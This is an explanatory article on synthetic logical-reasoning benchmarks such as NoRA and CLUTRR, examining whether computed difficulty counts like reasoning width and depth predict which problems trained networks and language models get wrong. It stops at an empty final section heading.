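# Counting proofs as a measure of reasoning difficulty for trained models

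## Rule-based reasoning tests and the models that take them

A synthetic reasoning problem is a puzzle written by a computer program. The program applies a fixed list of rules to randomly chosen facts, works out what follows, and turns one of the consequences into a question. Researchers use such problems to test neural networks, and increasingly to train them, because the supply is unlimited and software can check every answer. The program can also grade each problem, usually by a count, most often of the inference steps in a solution. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduced the NoRA benchmark, which also counts the separate derivations in a full solution, a measure called "reasoning width". These counts describe the problem, and experiments are needed to establish whether they also predict which problems a trained network will get wrong.

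### A small family story

Take a story with three facts:

- Nadia is the mother of Omar.
- Omar is the father of Petra.
- Petra is the sister of Quentin.

The query is: what is Nadia to Quentin? The story does not state it, but two rules settle it:

- If X is the father of Y, and Y is the sister of Z, then X is the father of Z.
- If X is the mother of Y, and Y is the father of Z, then X is the grandmother of Z.

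Applying the father-and-sister rule to Omar, Petra and Quentin shows that Omar is Quentin's father. Applying the mother-and-father rule to Nadia, Omar and Quentin then shows that Nadia is Quentin's grandmother. These two rule applications form a derivation, or proof, of the answer. Logicians say that the facts and the rules together *entail* the conclusion: whenever the facts and rules hold, the conclusion holds too. In the notation of Datalog, a simple logic language that many benchmarks use, the grandmother rule reads

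grandmother_of(X, Z) ← mother_of(X, Y) ∧ father_of(Y, Z).

The capital letters stand for any people, so the rule also applies to names that occur in no other story. A benchmark's world rules are the rules that hold in all of its stories. In NoRA, they include constraints, which forbid certain combinations of facts. For example, an underage person cannot be anyone's parent.

A story of this kind is also a graph. Each person is a node, and each fact is a labelled edge between two nodes:

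Nadia —mother of→ Omar —father of→ Petra —sister of→ Quentin

A path between two entities is a chain of edges that connects them. Here a single path of three edges runs from Nadia to Quentin. Each rule application in the derivation replaces two neighbouring edges with one, until only one edge is left, so a path of *k* edges takes *k* − 1 applications. Das and colleagues call this style of solution path-based reasoning.

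Not every problem reduces to it. Suppose the story said only that Nadia is a *parent* of Omar, and added that Nadia is the sister of Rosa. A solver that cannot guess gender from names would need the fact about Rosa to tell whether Nadia is Quentin's grandmother or grandfather. Such a fact is an off-path edge, because Rosa is not on any path between Nadia and Quentin.

The number of steps can also run well ahead of the length of the path. In a miniature world that Das and colleagues use for illustration, Ram and Irfan are schoolmates and Lola is Ram's parent, and the task is to show that Irfan lives in the same place as Lola. The path has two edges. The derivation has six steps:

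1. Ram lives in the same place as Irfan, because they are schoolmates.
2. Irfan therefore lives in the same place as Ram.
3. Ram is underage, because he has a schoolmate.
4. Lola lives in the same place as Ram, because she is the parent of an underage person.
5. Ram therefore lives in the same place as Lola.
6. Irfan lives in the same place as Lola, by way of Ram.

Steps 2 and 5 only reverse a relation, which most people would do without noticing, but they still count. An answer's reasoning depth is the smallest number of rule applications that yields it, which is six here.

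### Why test makers grade their problems

A network that has seen thousands of solved problems may answer a new one because it resembles an old one. To guard against this, test makers train models on easier problems and test them on harder ones that combine the same rules in ways absent from the training data. These tests aim to measure systematic generalization, which *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau, 2021) describes as recombining known units in new ways. This design works only if test makers know which problems are harder before any model attempts them.

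Once models can solve all the easy problems, those problems no longer separate good models from bad, and models learn little from them. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) explains that generators therefore have a depth setting that users can increase. However, this setting normally fixes only the length of one proof that the generator planted.

The historical example is *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of short family stories. Its generator creates a random family, picks a relation between two members as the answer, and works backwards to a set of *k* facts that imply it. It then turns the facts into prose, using about 6,000 paraphrases that crowd workers wrote. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother Boyd. Boyd then takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related.

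Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories with two or three facts, or with two to four, and tested them on stories with two to ten. They withheld some of the longer combinations of rules from training but none of the two-fact ones, so every rule appeared in training. These numbers count facts, and a chain of ten facts takes nine compositions, although the literature often describes the setup as training on at most four reasoning steps and testing on up to ten.

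Every model's accuracy fell as the chains grew. The researchers also tested people on the stories. Crowd workers under time pressure got more than 70% right on stories with up to three facts and 40–50% on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every story they saw, including the longest in that trial, which had six facts. So even in 2019, chain length predicted failure for only some solvers.

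The answers in such a benchmark are correct by convention. If Petra and Quentin were half-siblings, for example, Omar might not be related to Quentin at all. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) reports that of 2,307 CLUTRR questions whose solutions avoid the doubtful step-family and in-law inferences, only 330 also avoid sibling inferences that would fail for half-siblings. These conventions don't harm the test if the model knows or can learn them, but every count of steps depends on the benchmark's rules.

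### Two kinds of learned reasoner

A learned reasoner is a neural network that has acquired its way of answering from training data. Two very different kinds take these tests.

One kind is a small, specialised network, which Das and colleagues could train and test in an hour or less on a single graphics card. It is trained on story graphs, each with two named entities and the relations that hold between them. The network is not given the rules (NoRA has 284), so it has to induce them from examples and then chain them. Many of these systems are graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each entity and repeatedly update it from the lists of the entity's neighbours.

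The edge transformer, which Bergen and colleagues introduced, keeps a list of numbers for each *pair* of entities instead. To update the pair (*i*, *j*), it looks at every third entity *l* and combines what it holds on (*i*, *l*) with what it holds on (*l*, *j*):

a(i, j) = Σ_l α(i, l, j) · v(i, l, j)

Here v(i, l, j) is the combined information from the two pairs, and α(i, l, j) is a learned weight for how much that third entity matters (a final linear map is left out). For the pair Nadia and Quentin, a well-trained network would put most of the weight on Omar. The operation resembles a rule that composes two relations. An ordinary transformer keeps one state per item, so its state for Nadia would have to record both her relations and whom each one is with. The edge transformer beat all its rivals by wide margins when Bergen and colleagues tested it on CLUTRR graphs. It was also the strongest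 model overall on NoRA.

The other kind is the large language model. Its general training data includes text about families, and a tester can also write the rules into the prompt. Das and colleagues did this with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, supplying all the world rules and two worked examples. The rules were already largely familiar to the models. In a separate check, o4-mini was given only the conditions of each NoRA rule and had to supply the conclusion or judge whether the combination was possible. It was right for 96% of the rules.

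The same wrong answer can therefore have different causes. A small network may not have induced the rule, or may have induced it but failed to chain it. A language model with the rules in its prompt is less likely to fail because it lacks a rule, but on a benchmark like CLUTRR it also has to extract the facts from prose.

### Scores and shortcuts

In NoRA, several relations can hold between the same two people, so Ann may be both Todd's aunt and his maternal aunt. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of queries for which the predicted set of relations equals the correct set. A model that answers "aunt" and omits "maternal aunt" gets no credit for that query. On NoRA's test of off-path reasoning, one version of the edge transformer reached 3.7% by exact match but 50% by weighted F1, a score that gives credit for each relation the model gets right. On CLUTRR, where each query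 has one answer, exact match is the same as ordinary accuracy.

Neither score shows how the model arrived at its answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For reasoning tests, a more useful definition is the narrower one of a way to reach the right answer that skips reasoning the problem was meant to require.

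NoRA's designers anticipated one shortcut. The only relation they had planned between a person and a place was "living in", so a network could have answered every such query correctly without reading the story. They added a "not living in" relation to prevent this. Harder test problems are supposed to expose the shortcuts that nobody foresees, on the theory that a shortcut that works on easy problems will fail on hard ones. But this depends on how difficulty is graded. If a problem gets a higher grade because of material that the shortcut ignores, the shortcut will still work.

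### Two meanings of "hard"

*Computed* difficulty is a property of the problem. Reasoning depth and similar counts describe the work required of an ideal solver, a procedure that applies the stated rules exactly and checks every case the problem logically contains. A program can calculate these counts without running any model. *Measured* difficulty is how often a particular model fails, which can only be found by running that model. Juran and colleagues write, "Difficulty for models is measured, never certified."

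In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small layer that, like the edge transformer, works on pairs of entities. Given the story graphs from the CLUTRR benchmark, it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules and got all 826 test stories with five to ten facts right, so extra length did not lower its accuracy. Mohsenvand had scored four earlier builds on the same test stories. Those builds learned spurious rules, and the worst of them got 6.7% on one version of the test. When the same layer relied on a 7-billion-parameter language model to read the stories, its best version reached about 65%. GPT-5, asked directly, had scored 73% on that test in an earlier study that Mohsenvand cites.

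Length does go with failure when language models work from the text. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, had several models reason step by step through CLUTRR stories:

| Model | 2–3 facts | 8–10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 57% | 19% |

The computed length is the same in each column, but the failure rates differ widely. It is also unclear whether chaining causes the errors. In another condition, Chen and Ma had the model only extract the facts, and used an exact table of rules to compose the relations. GPT-5.4's score still fell from 93% to 70%, so much of the apparent effect of longer reasoning may come from having to read longer stories.

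Measured difficulty can also change when computed difficulty does not. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) posed 500 kinship graphs twice, once in ordinary words and once in nonsense words that the prompt defined, such as "wug" for siblings. The graph, the query and the answer stayed the same. Without visible working, the language model Qwen3.8-27B got 64.6% right in ordinary words and 29.0% in nonsense words, and Gemma 4 31B got 98.2% and 86.2%. Some of Qwen's gap reflects answers outside the permitted list of relations, which were scored as wrong. The gap nearly disappeared in both models when they had 512 tokens to reason before answering, so it is not a fixed inability. No count taken from the graph could have predicted the gap, since the count would be the same for both versions.

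A count could still rank problems correctly for a given model, even if wording and reading add errors of their own. It remains to be settled whether computed difficulty predicts measured difficulty, that is, whether a particular learned reasoner gets problems with a higher count wrong more often, other things being equal. *Project Auto-World* (2026), a study that searches automatically for problems that defeat edge transformers, points out that test makers need a measure of difficulty to build a test but do not know beforehand what will be difficult for a model. It adds that a good score on a test built around the wrong measure can hide the model's real weaknesses.

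## How derivations and refinements are counted

Das and colleagues grade each NoRA query with four numbers: reasoning width, reasoning depth, backtrack load and off-path edge count. They define all four for stories that leave some facts open, so the definitions begin with ambiguity.

### Ambiguous facts and refinements

An ambiguous fact lists several alternatives without settling which of them is true. Ordinary text is full of them: in "Ann met Beth after her brother called", the brother could be Ann's or Beth's. NoRA writes such facts in the notation of Answer Set Programming, a logic language related to Datalog:

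1 { living_in(bob, paris); living_in(bob, rome) } 1

The numbers outside the braces give the smallest and largest number of alternatives that can be true, so Bob lives in exactly one of the two cities. Every ambiguous fact in NoRA has two or three alternatives, and either exactly one or at least one of them is true. The alternatives differ only in the second entity, which is either the place where a person lives or someone that person is related to. Small networks receive the fact about Bob as an extra node in the story graph. An edge labelled "living in" runs from Bob to this node, and edges labelled "exactly 1 is true" run from the node to Paris and Rome.

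A refinement is a version of the story in which every ambiguous fact has been settled one way. The world rules then add everything that follows from its facts. If the result breaks a constraint, the refinement is contradictory and is discarded. Otherwise it is consistent, and Das and colleagues call the full set of facts that hold in it an answer set. The generator keeps only stories with at least one consistent refinement.

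One of their examples has two ambiguous facts:

- John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and is a schoolmate of Eve.
- Mary is a colleague of Bob.
- Bob lives in Paris or in Rome.
- Eve is the child of Ann or of Paul.

There are four refinements. John has a schoolmate, so he is underage. Underage children live where their parents live, so Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues live in the same place, so Bob lives in Rome too. Nobody can live in two places, so both refinements with Bob in Paris are contradictory. Two consistent refinements remain, one in which Eve is Ann's child and one in which she is Paul's.

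The correct answer to a query about *x* and *y* is the set of relations that hold between them in every consistent refinement:

R = ⋂ { rels(x, y, A) : A is an answer set of the story }

Here rels(x, y, A) is the set of relations between *x* and *y* in the answer set A, and ⋂ keeps only the relations that all these sets share. Database theorists use the same idea for incomplete data and call the result the "certain answers". For Mary and Rome, the answer is "living in". For Eve and Ann, it is the empty set, because Eve is Ann's child in only one of the two consistent refinements. NoRA does not pose queries with empty answers, since its generator builds each query from a fact that holds in every answer set but is not stated in the story.

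### Why not simply count refinements?

A story with N ambiguous facts, each with two possibilities, has 2^N refinements because the choices multiply. Two such facts give four refinements, three give eight, and ten give 1,024. An "exactly one of three" ambiguity multiplies the count by three, and "at least one of three" multiplies it by seven, because any non-empty selection is allowed.

Das and colleagues considered this number as a measure of difficulty but rejected it because an ambiguous fact may play no role in deriving the answer. A NoRA story contains 30 to 75 facts about 20 to 50 entities, so many of the facts can be irrelevant. Each irrelevant two-way ambiguity doubles the number of refinements without changing the derivation of the answer.

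*ZebraLogic* (2025) is a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver assigns the values of M attributes to N houses. Each attribute allows N! arrangements, so there are (N!)^M candidate grids: 36 for three houses and two attributes, and about 25 billion for five of each. The benchmark groups puzzles by this number and also reports the average number of conflicts that Z3, an automatic solver, encounters over 32 runs. A conflict is a point where Z3's current assignment leads to a contradiction and it has to backtrack. Simple forward inference is typically enough to solve a puzzle with no conflicts.

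The number of conflicts can rise without a similar rise in the number of candidate grids. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) uses a variant of the benchmark with substantially more conflicts but a broadly similar number of candidate grids. Reasoning width is more like the conflict count, although it also counts proofs of the answer and does not depend on a solver's search order.

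### The formula for reasoning width

Instead of refinements, Das and colleagues count the distinct derivations that a full solution contains. For a relation *r* between *a* and *b* in a story S with refinements S₁, S₂, and so on:

width(r(a, b), S) = |{ proof(r(a, b), Sᵢ) : Sᵢ is consistent }| + |{ proof(⊥, Sᵢ) : Sᵢ is contradictory }|

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, and the vertical bars give the number of elements in a set. In words, width is the number of distinct proofs of the answer across the consistent refinements, plus the number of distinct proofs of contradiction across the others. Four conventions are needed to get a number out of this:

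- Each refinement contributes one proof, the shortest.
- If several proofs are equally short, the choice between them is arbitrary.
- Refinements that share a proof add only one to the count, because a set contains each element once.
- If several relations hold between the two entities, the query gets the width of the hardest one, meaning the one with the largest width.

Width therefore cannot exceed the number of refinements, and every query about an unambiguous story has width 1. Width can also depend on the arbitrary choice between equally short proofs. If two refinements both allow the same two shortest proofs, they add one to the width if the same proof is chosen for both, and two otherwise.

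### A worked example

In the example that Das and colleagues use to explain width, the task is to show that Ryan lives in a place called KGP. The story has these definite facts:

- Ryan is underage.
- Cole and Will are schoolmates.
- Sheila lives in the same place as Lalit.
- Lalit lives in KGP, and so does Phil.

It also has three ambiguous ones, each with exactly one true alternative:

- Ryan is the child of Brutus or of Cole.
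- Brutus is a colleague of Phil or of Sheila.
- Cole lives in East Rock or in Dwight.

That makes 2³ = 8 refinements:

| Ryan's parent | Brutus's colleague | Cole's home | Shortest derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutus | Phil | East Rock | Proof A |
| Brutus | Phil | Dwight | Proof A |
| Brutus | Sheila | East Rock | Proof B |
| Brutus | Sheila | Dwight | Proof B |
| Cole | Phil | East Rock | Contradiction C |
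| Cole | Phil | Dwight | Contradiction C |
| Cole | Sheila | East Rock | Contradiction C |
| Cole | Sheila | Dwight | Contradiction C |

Proof A has two steps. First, Brutus lives in KGP because his colleague Phil does. Second, Ryan lives in KGP because he is underage and his parent Brutus lives there.

Proof B has three steps. Sheila lives in KGP because she lives in the same place as Lalit. Brutus lives in KGP because his colleague Sheila does. Ryan lives there because Brutus does.

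Contradiction C arises without KGP. In these refinements Cole is Ryan's parent, but he also has a schoolmate, so he is underage, and an underage person cannot be a parent.

There are two distinct proofs of the answer and one proof of contradiction, so the width is 2 + 1 = 3. Cole's home appears in none of these proofs, so without that ambiguous fact the story would have four refinements but still have width 3. If the original story had ten more ambiguous facts that were irrelevant and caused no contradictions, it would have 2¹³ = 8,192 refinements and still have width 3.

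An ideal solver needs all three derivations here. Without contradiction C, it could not rule out that Ryan lives with Cole in East Rock or Dwight. But the formula counts derivations whether or not they are needed. In the story about Mary and Bob, the query about Mary and Rome has width 2. In the refinements where Bob lives in Rome, the shortest proof infers Mary's home from his, and in those where he lives in Paris there is a contradiction. Yet the longer proof by way of John works in all four refinements, and a solver that finds it can ignore both ambiguous facts. The part of the formula that counts contradictions does not depend on the query, so every query about a story has the same number of contradictions added to its width, whether or not its answer depends on ruling anything out. This affected how models scored on high-width problems.

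### Depth, backtrack load and off-path edges

Width adds up the cases, while reasoning depth depends only on the longest one. For each refinement, Das and colleagues take the fewest steps needed to prove the answer or, if the refinement is contradictory, to expose the contradiction. The depth of the query is the largest of these numbers. In the story about Ryan, proof B is the longest derivation, so the depth is 3, counting the steps given above. A strict NoRA count would add a step for turning "Ryan is a child of Brutus" into "Brutus is a parent of Ryan".

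The other two measures are meant to show how far a problem departs from path-based reasoning. Backtrack load is the number of steps in a derivation divided by the number of entities involved:

BL = steps / entities

For example, suppose Tim is Lisa's father and Mona is Lisa's sister. Showing that Mona is Tim's daughter takes six steps under NoRA's rules, because the rules go through general relations such as "parent" and "sibling" and establish Mona's gender separately. Six steps over three people give a backtrack load of 2. The chain from Nadia to Quentin in the earlier family story takes two steps over four people, which gives a load of 0.5. Any purely path-based derivation has a load below 1.

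A derivation's off-path edge count is the number of off-path edges it uses. The count is 1 in the version of the family story where the solver needs the fact about Rosa.

Backtrack load and off-path edge count measure different things. Tim, Lisa and Mona lie on one path, so their off-path edge count is 0, but their backtrack load is high because the solver has to go over that path several times. Unlike the off-path edge count, backtrack load depends on how the rules are written, as depth does. In the pool of generated stories from which Das and colleagues drew their datasets, the correlation between the two measures was 0.32 with ambiguous facts and 0.47 without.

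Backtrack load and off-path edge count both ignore contradictory refinements, so a long or roundabout refutation can raise a query's depth without raising either measure. For the test set of deep problems, Das and colleagues also required a depth above 6 in a consistent refinement, so that a long refutation alone would not qualify a query.

The training set caps all four numbers, and each of the harder test sets goes beyond the cap on one of them:

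| Measure | How refinements are combined | Training set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | largest value over all refinements | up to 6 | above 6 |
| Reasoning width | number of distinct derivations | up to 5 | above 5 |
| Backtrack load | largest value over consistent refinements | up to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| Off-path edge count | largest value over consistent refinements | up to 2 | 3 or more |

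### Required cases and alternative proofs

"Number of proofs" can mean two things. One is the number of required cases, which a solver must all check. In the story about Ryan, proofs A and B belong to different cases. A solver that has found proof A cannot stop there, because Brutus's colleague may be Sheila instead of Phil. The answer follows only if every case either leads to it or ends in contradiction, so more required cases should mean more work.

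A problem can also have several alternative proofs, any one of which is enough. Having more of them doesn't necessarily add work and may reduce it, since the solver has more chances to find one. And–or trees, a standard way of drawing how a goal breaks down into subgoals, show required cases as "and" branches, which must all succeed, and alternative proofs as "or" branches, at least one of which must succeed.

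Width takes only one proof from each refinement because it is meant to count required cases. If the story also said that Ryan lives in the same place as Tara and that Tara lives in KGP, a single step would prove the answer in all four consistent refinements. This additional proof would reduce the problem's width from 3 to 2.

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts alternative proofs. It identifies each proof by the premises it uses, and a set of premises counts if it entails the conclusion and no smaller part of it does. In the opening example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The escort route needs two premises, and the other two need three each. The benchmark has 900 problems, each with between 2 and 19 such sets, and groups the problems into three difficulty tiers by the number of sets.

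They asked 16 language models, all from 2025, to give as many proofs of each conclusion as possible. The table compares the lowest tier (2–4 proofs) with the highest (8 or more) for five of them:

| Model | Found at least one proof: lowest tier | Highest tier | Share of all proofs found: lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 97% | 70% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 82% | 93% | 54% | 26% |
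| o3 | 54% | 66% | 28% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20% | 24% | 9% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 12% | 6% | 1% |

Finding one proof did not get harder as the number of proofs grew. Fourteen of the 16 models succeeded more often in the highest tier than in the lowest, and the other two did worse by at most two points. Differences in proof length are unlikely to be hiding an effect, because the number of proofs in this benchmark is almost uncorrelated with their average length (correlation 0.06).

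Every model found a smaller share of the proofs in the highest tier, partly because those problems have more proofs to find. Gemini 3 Pro's shares correspond to at most 2.8 proofs per problem in the lowest tier and at least 3.9 in the highest, so it found more proofs but fell further short of the full list. The tiers therefore measure difficulty only if the task is to list every proof, because the alternative proofs are then required.

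The number of alternative proofs also seems to matter little in training. Juran and colleagues compared fine-tuning a small language model on problems with several minimal proofs (proofs with no superfluous steps) to fine-tuning it on single-proof problems whose shortest proofs were equally long. The choice affected accuracy on only two of eight tests, by at most three points, and each kind of training did better on one of the two.

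A problem with alternative proofs can still be hard. Juran and colleagues describe a problem with two ten-step proofs that share nothing, so no particular step is mandatory, but any solution takes ten steps. They also distinguish two ways alternatives arise. In a *re-routed* problem, the proofs combine the same premises in different ways, and the number of these proofs depends on the rule set. In an *over-determined* problem, more than one set of the premises is sufficient to prove the conclusion, as in the vault example. They audited LogicGraph and found that no problem in its highest tier had a premise that every proof needs.

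### Measuring the shape of one proof

A generator can also ignore cases and alternatives and grade a problem by the structure of a single proof. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) does this for arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Isabella has 17 apples, and Lucy has 10 more than Isabella. John has 11 and Emily has 19. Lucy has more apples than Sam, and the difference is the same as that between John's and Emily's. How many does Sam have?

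The solution takes three steps: Lucy has 27 apples, the difference between John and Emily is 8, and so Sam has 27 − 8 = 19. Drawn as a tree, the proof has the answer at the root and the five given facts at the leaves. Opedal and colleagues describe such a tree in four ways:

- *Depth* is the length of the longest route from the root to a leaf, here 2.
- *Width* is the number of leaves, here 5.
- *Shape* is linear if every step uses at most one previously derived conclusion, and nonlinear otherwise. This tree is nonlinear, because the last step combines two derived conclusions.
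- *Ordering* is the order in which the text presents the facts, compared with their order in the tree.

Depth and width have other meanings in NoRA. NoRA's depth counts every step, so this proof would have a depth of 3. Its width in NoRA would be 1, because nothing in the problem is ambiguous. In MathGAP, a wide problem has many given facts, all of which go into the same proof.

The width of a MathGAP problem, meaning its number of facts, can still grow exponentially with depth. Linear comparison problems have one more fact than their depth, so a problem of depth 9 has 10 facts. In nonlinear problems, the number of facts roughly doubles with each level, from 10 at depth 3 to 20 or 21 at depth 4 and 84 or 85 at depth 6. This resembles the growth of 2^N, but here a solver needs every fact.

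Opedal and colleagues could therefore compare linear and nonlinear problems with the same number of facts. With ten facts each, most of the models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, did considerably worse on nonlinear problems of depth 3 than on linear problems of depth 9. Ranking the problems by depth alone would have given the opposite order. The tree's shape may not fully explain the difference. Opedal and colleagues point out that nonlinear problems require a model to hold on to intermediate results for longer, and that they also use an unusual type of sentence that compares two differences and is probably rare in training data. They found errors related to both difficulties in the models' answers.

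## Why a high derivation count did not make queries hard

Das and colleagues introduced reasoning width to grade problems with ambiguous facts, which they expected to be a significant challenge for neural networks. They trained networks on problems with a width of at most 5 and tested them on Test-W, where every problem has a width above 5. The other three counts stay within the training limits of 6 for depth, 1.5 for backtrack load and 2 for off-path edges. Every relation queried in the test also appears in the training data. If a network did much worse on Test-W than on unseen problems from the training range, the greater width would therefore be the likely cause.

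### The scores

Four of the networks are transformers. Two are versions of the edge transformer, and two are versions of an older design, the relation-aware transformer (RAT), which keeps one state per entity and uses the relations to help compute its attention weights. An edge transformer has a single slot for each pair of entities, so it cannot naturally represent two facts about the same pair. The single-edge version keeps one arbitrarily chosen fact, while the multi-edge version averages them. The remaining networks are graph neural networks: NBFNet, R-GCN and two versions of EpiGNN, a design for combining evidence from several paths. Das and colleagues left out systems that can only follow paths. They also left out a system that simulates logic programming because it was too slow for so many rules and could not represent constraints.

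| Model | Training range | Test-W |
|---|---|---|
| Edge transformer, multi-edge | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| RAT, multi-edge | 90.0% | 66.8% |
| Edge transformer, single-edge | 88.5% | 70.3% |
| RAT, single-edge | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| NBFNet | 57.6% | 46.0% |
| EpiGNN (multiplication) | 52.0% | 49.1% |
| EpiGNN (minimum) | 45.1% | 45.6% |
| R-GCN | 34.7% | 28.3% |

(Exact-match accuracy. The table leaves out two networks trained with an objective that does not suit queries with several answers. They scored 17.6% and 0% on Test-W.)

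The best model, the multi-edge edge transformer, lost 11 points. Das and colleagues write that most models did nearly as well on Test-W as on the training splits, though the multi-edge RAT lost 23 points. These losses are small compared with those on off-path problems, where no model got more than 6% right. The edge transformer's accuracy also declined very little as width rose within Test-W. The two versions of EpiGNN and R-GCN lost the least, but they already got between 48% and 65% of the problems in the training range wrong.

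The results for backtrack load were stranger. Two test sets contain problems with a load above 1.5, one with ambiguous facts and one without. Ambiguity should only make such problems harder, yet the multi-edge edge transformer got 78.5% right with ambiguity and 5.6% without. The multi-edge RAT got 54.0% and 2.3%, and the single-edge edge transformer got 24.5% and 10.4%.

Each of these pairs compares a network trained and tested on ambiguous problems with one trained and tested on unambiguous problems. The gap could therefore come from the training data, the test problems, or both. Running one trained network on both test sets would help distinguish these possibilities.

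Das and colleagues attribute both surprising results to shortcuts, which they say the models used to solve most of the ambiguous problems. Their detailed evidence concerns Test-W.

### Two queries with the same width

A small story illustrates the problem. Rob is a colleague of either Sean or Shah. Sean lives in a place called U. Shah is underage, and under NoRA's rules an underage person cannot be anyone's colleague. Rob is also male and Daisy's sibling.

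The one ambiguous fact gives two refinements, and the story gives rise to two queries:

| | What is Rob to Daisy? | What is Rob to U? |
|---|---|---|
| If Sean is the colleague | Rob is a male sibling, so he is her brother | Sean lives in U, so Rob does too |
| If Shah is the colleague | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Width | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Does the answer depend on excluding Shah? | No | Yes |

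For Rob and Daisy, a solver can ignore the ambiguous fact. Das and colleagues call this a shortcut because their ideal reasoner goes through both refinements, but the proof is sound. NoRA's definite rules only add conclusions, so settling an ambiguous fact never cancels anything a solver has already derived. Whatever follows from the unambiguous facts alone must therefore hold in every consistent refinement, and a perfect logician looking for the least work would also skip the case analysis.

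The count does not match this query's difficulty because it includes the contradiction about Shah, which is irrelevant to whose brother Rob is.

In the query about U, by contrast, Rob's home would be undetermined if Shah were an adult who lived elsewhere. To prove the answer, a solver has to rule Shah out using the constraint that underage people cannot be colleagues.

Ninety of NoRA's 284 rules are constraints. Training examples include only relations that hold, so none of them labels a contradiction. The network gets direct feedback about a constraint only from queries whose answers depend on ruling something out. If most queries resemble the one about Rob and Daisy, training does little to teach the network the constraints.

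### High width with nothing to resolve

The formula allows cases far more lopsided than Rob and Daisy's. The example below follows from Das and colleagues' definition but is not from their paper.

Suppose Ivo is a colleague of Jana, and Jana lives in Oslo. We can derive in one step that Ivo lives in Oslo. Now add *k* ambiguous facts about people unconnected to Ivo or Jana. Each fact says that some person is a colleague of exactly one of two others, either an adult or a child who has a schoolmate. The child is underage and cannot be a colleague, so only the adult is possible. Choosing the child leads to a separate contradiction for each ambiguous fact.

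The width of the query about Ivo and Oslo works out as follows:

1. Each of the *k* facts has two options, so there are 2^k refinements.
2. The only consistent refinement is the one that takes the possible option every time. It contributes one proof, the single step about Ivo.
3. The other 2^k − 1 refinements are contradictory. Each contributes its shortest proof of a contradiction, and that proof always concerns one of the *k* impossible options.
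4. All *k* contradictions enter the count, because for each impossible option there is a refinement in which it is the only one.

If each contradiction has a single shortest proof, this gives

width = 1 + k

With *k* = 5 there are 32 refinements. One is consistent, five contain exactly one impossible option, and the other 26 contain several impossible options and add nothing new. The width is 6, which is enough for Test-W. The query also meets the other limits: its answer takes one step, each contradiction takes one or two steps, the backtrack load is 1/3, and there are no off-path edges. Yet a solver can answer it without resolving any ambiguity.

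When each fact has three options, fewer facts are needed to produce many refinements. If exactly one option is true and two of the three are impossible, each fact adds 2 to the width. Three such facts give 27 refinements and a width of 7.

Das and colleagues rejected the number of refinements as a measure because irrelevant ambiguous facts inflate it. Width avoids this problem when all of an irrelevant fact's options are possible, because such a fact adds nothing to the width. An irrelevant fact with an impossible option still increases the width, but by a fixed amount instead of doubling it.

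The same flaw affects which problems end up in Test-W. All queries about a story share its contradictions, so if a story has five separate contradictions, every query about it has a width of at least 6 and qualifies for Test-W if it meets the other limits. Filtering for high width therefore partly selects stories with many contradictions, and most queries about such a story may have nothing to do with those contradictions.

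### Which high-width problems are hard

To find the problems in which ambiguity really matters, Das and colleagues defined a *hard* ambiguous problem as one that meets two conditions:

- The derivation of the answer uses an ambiguous fact.
- The answer does not follow under every way of settling that fact, so the solver has to exclude at least one option because it violates a constraint.

Like width, this is a computed property. The query about Rob and U meets both conditions, while the query about Rob and Daisy fails the first.

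A problem can also meet only the first condition. In another of their examples, Sean is a parent of Daisy and the brother of either Lee or Joe. Either way, Sean is male, so he is Daisy's father. The solver uses the ambiguous fact but doesn't have to rule out either possibility.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes the same two situations for rules that conclude "A or B". A model has to work out which alternatives are eliminated and which lead to a shared conclusion. If Alice is a cat or a dog, she is a mammal either way, but a model needs more information to conclude that she is a cat.

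Alternatives that lead to the same conclusion can inflate width as well. The query about Sean and Daisy has a width of 2 because one proof mentions Lee and the other mentions Joe. If a derivation relied on three such facts, there would be 2³ = 8 different proofs and a width of 8, although a solver could handle the facts one at a time. NoRA's graph encoding may make the query even easier, because Sean's "brother of" edge leads to the extra node for the ambiguous fact and not directly to Lee or Joe. A network that has learned that anyone with an outgoing "brother of" edge is male can ignore the alternatives.

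Das and colleagues sorted Test-W by their definition and scored the edge transformer on each part:

| Problems in Test-W | Number | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 390 | 51% |
| All others | 6,062 | 81% |

Hard problems make up 390 of 6,452, or 6%. Weighting the two accuracies by the number of problems recovers the overall score:

(390 × 0.51 + 6,062 × 0.81) / 6,452 ≈ 0.79

This matches the 79.0% of the multi-edge version. The 390 hard problems barely affect the overall score, which would have been about 76% if the network had failed them all and 82% if it had solved them all. A reader who saw only the 79% could easily conclude that the network copes well with ambiguity.

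Hard problems account for only about one in seven of the network's errors on Test-W, roughly 190 out of 1,340. On the other problems it scored 81%, 9 points below its score in the training range, so Test-W is somewhat harder than the training range even where no option has to be excluded. High width may contribute to this, for instance when several different proofs lead to the answer, but so may anything that tends to come with it, such as more ambiguous facts in the story graph.

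### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

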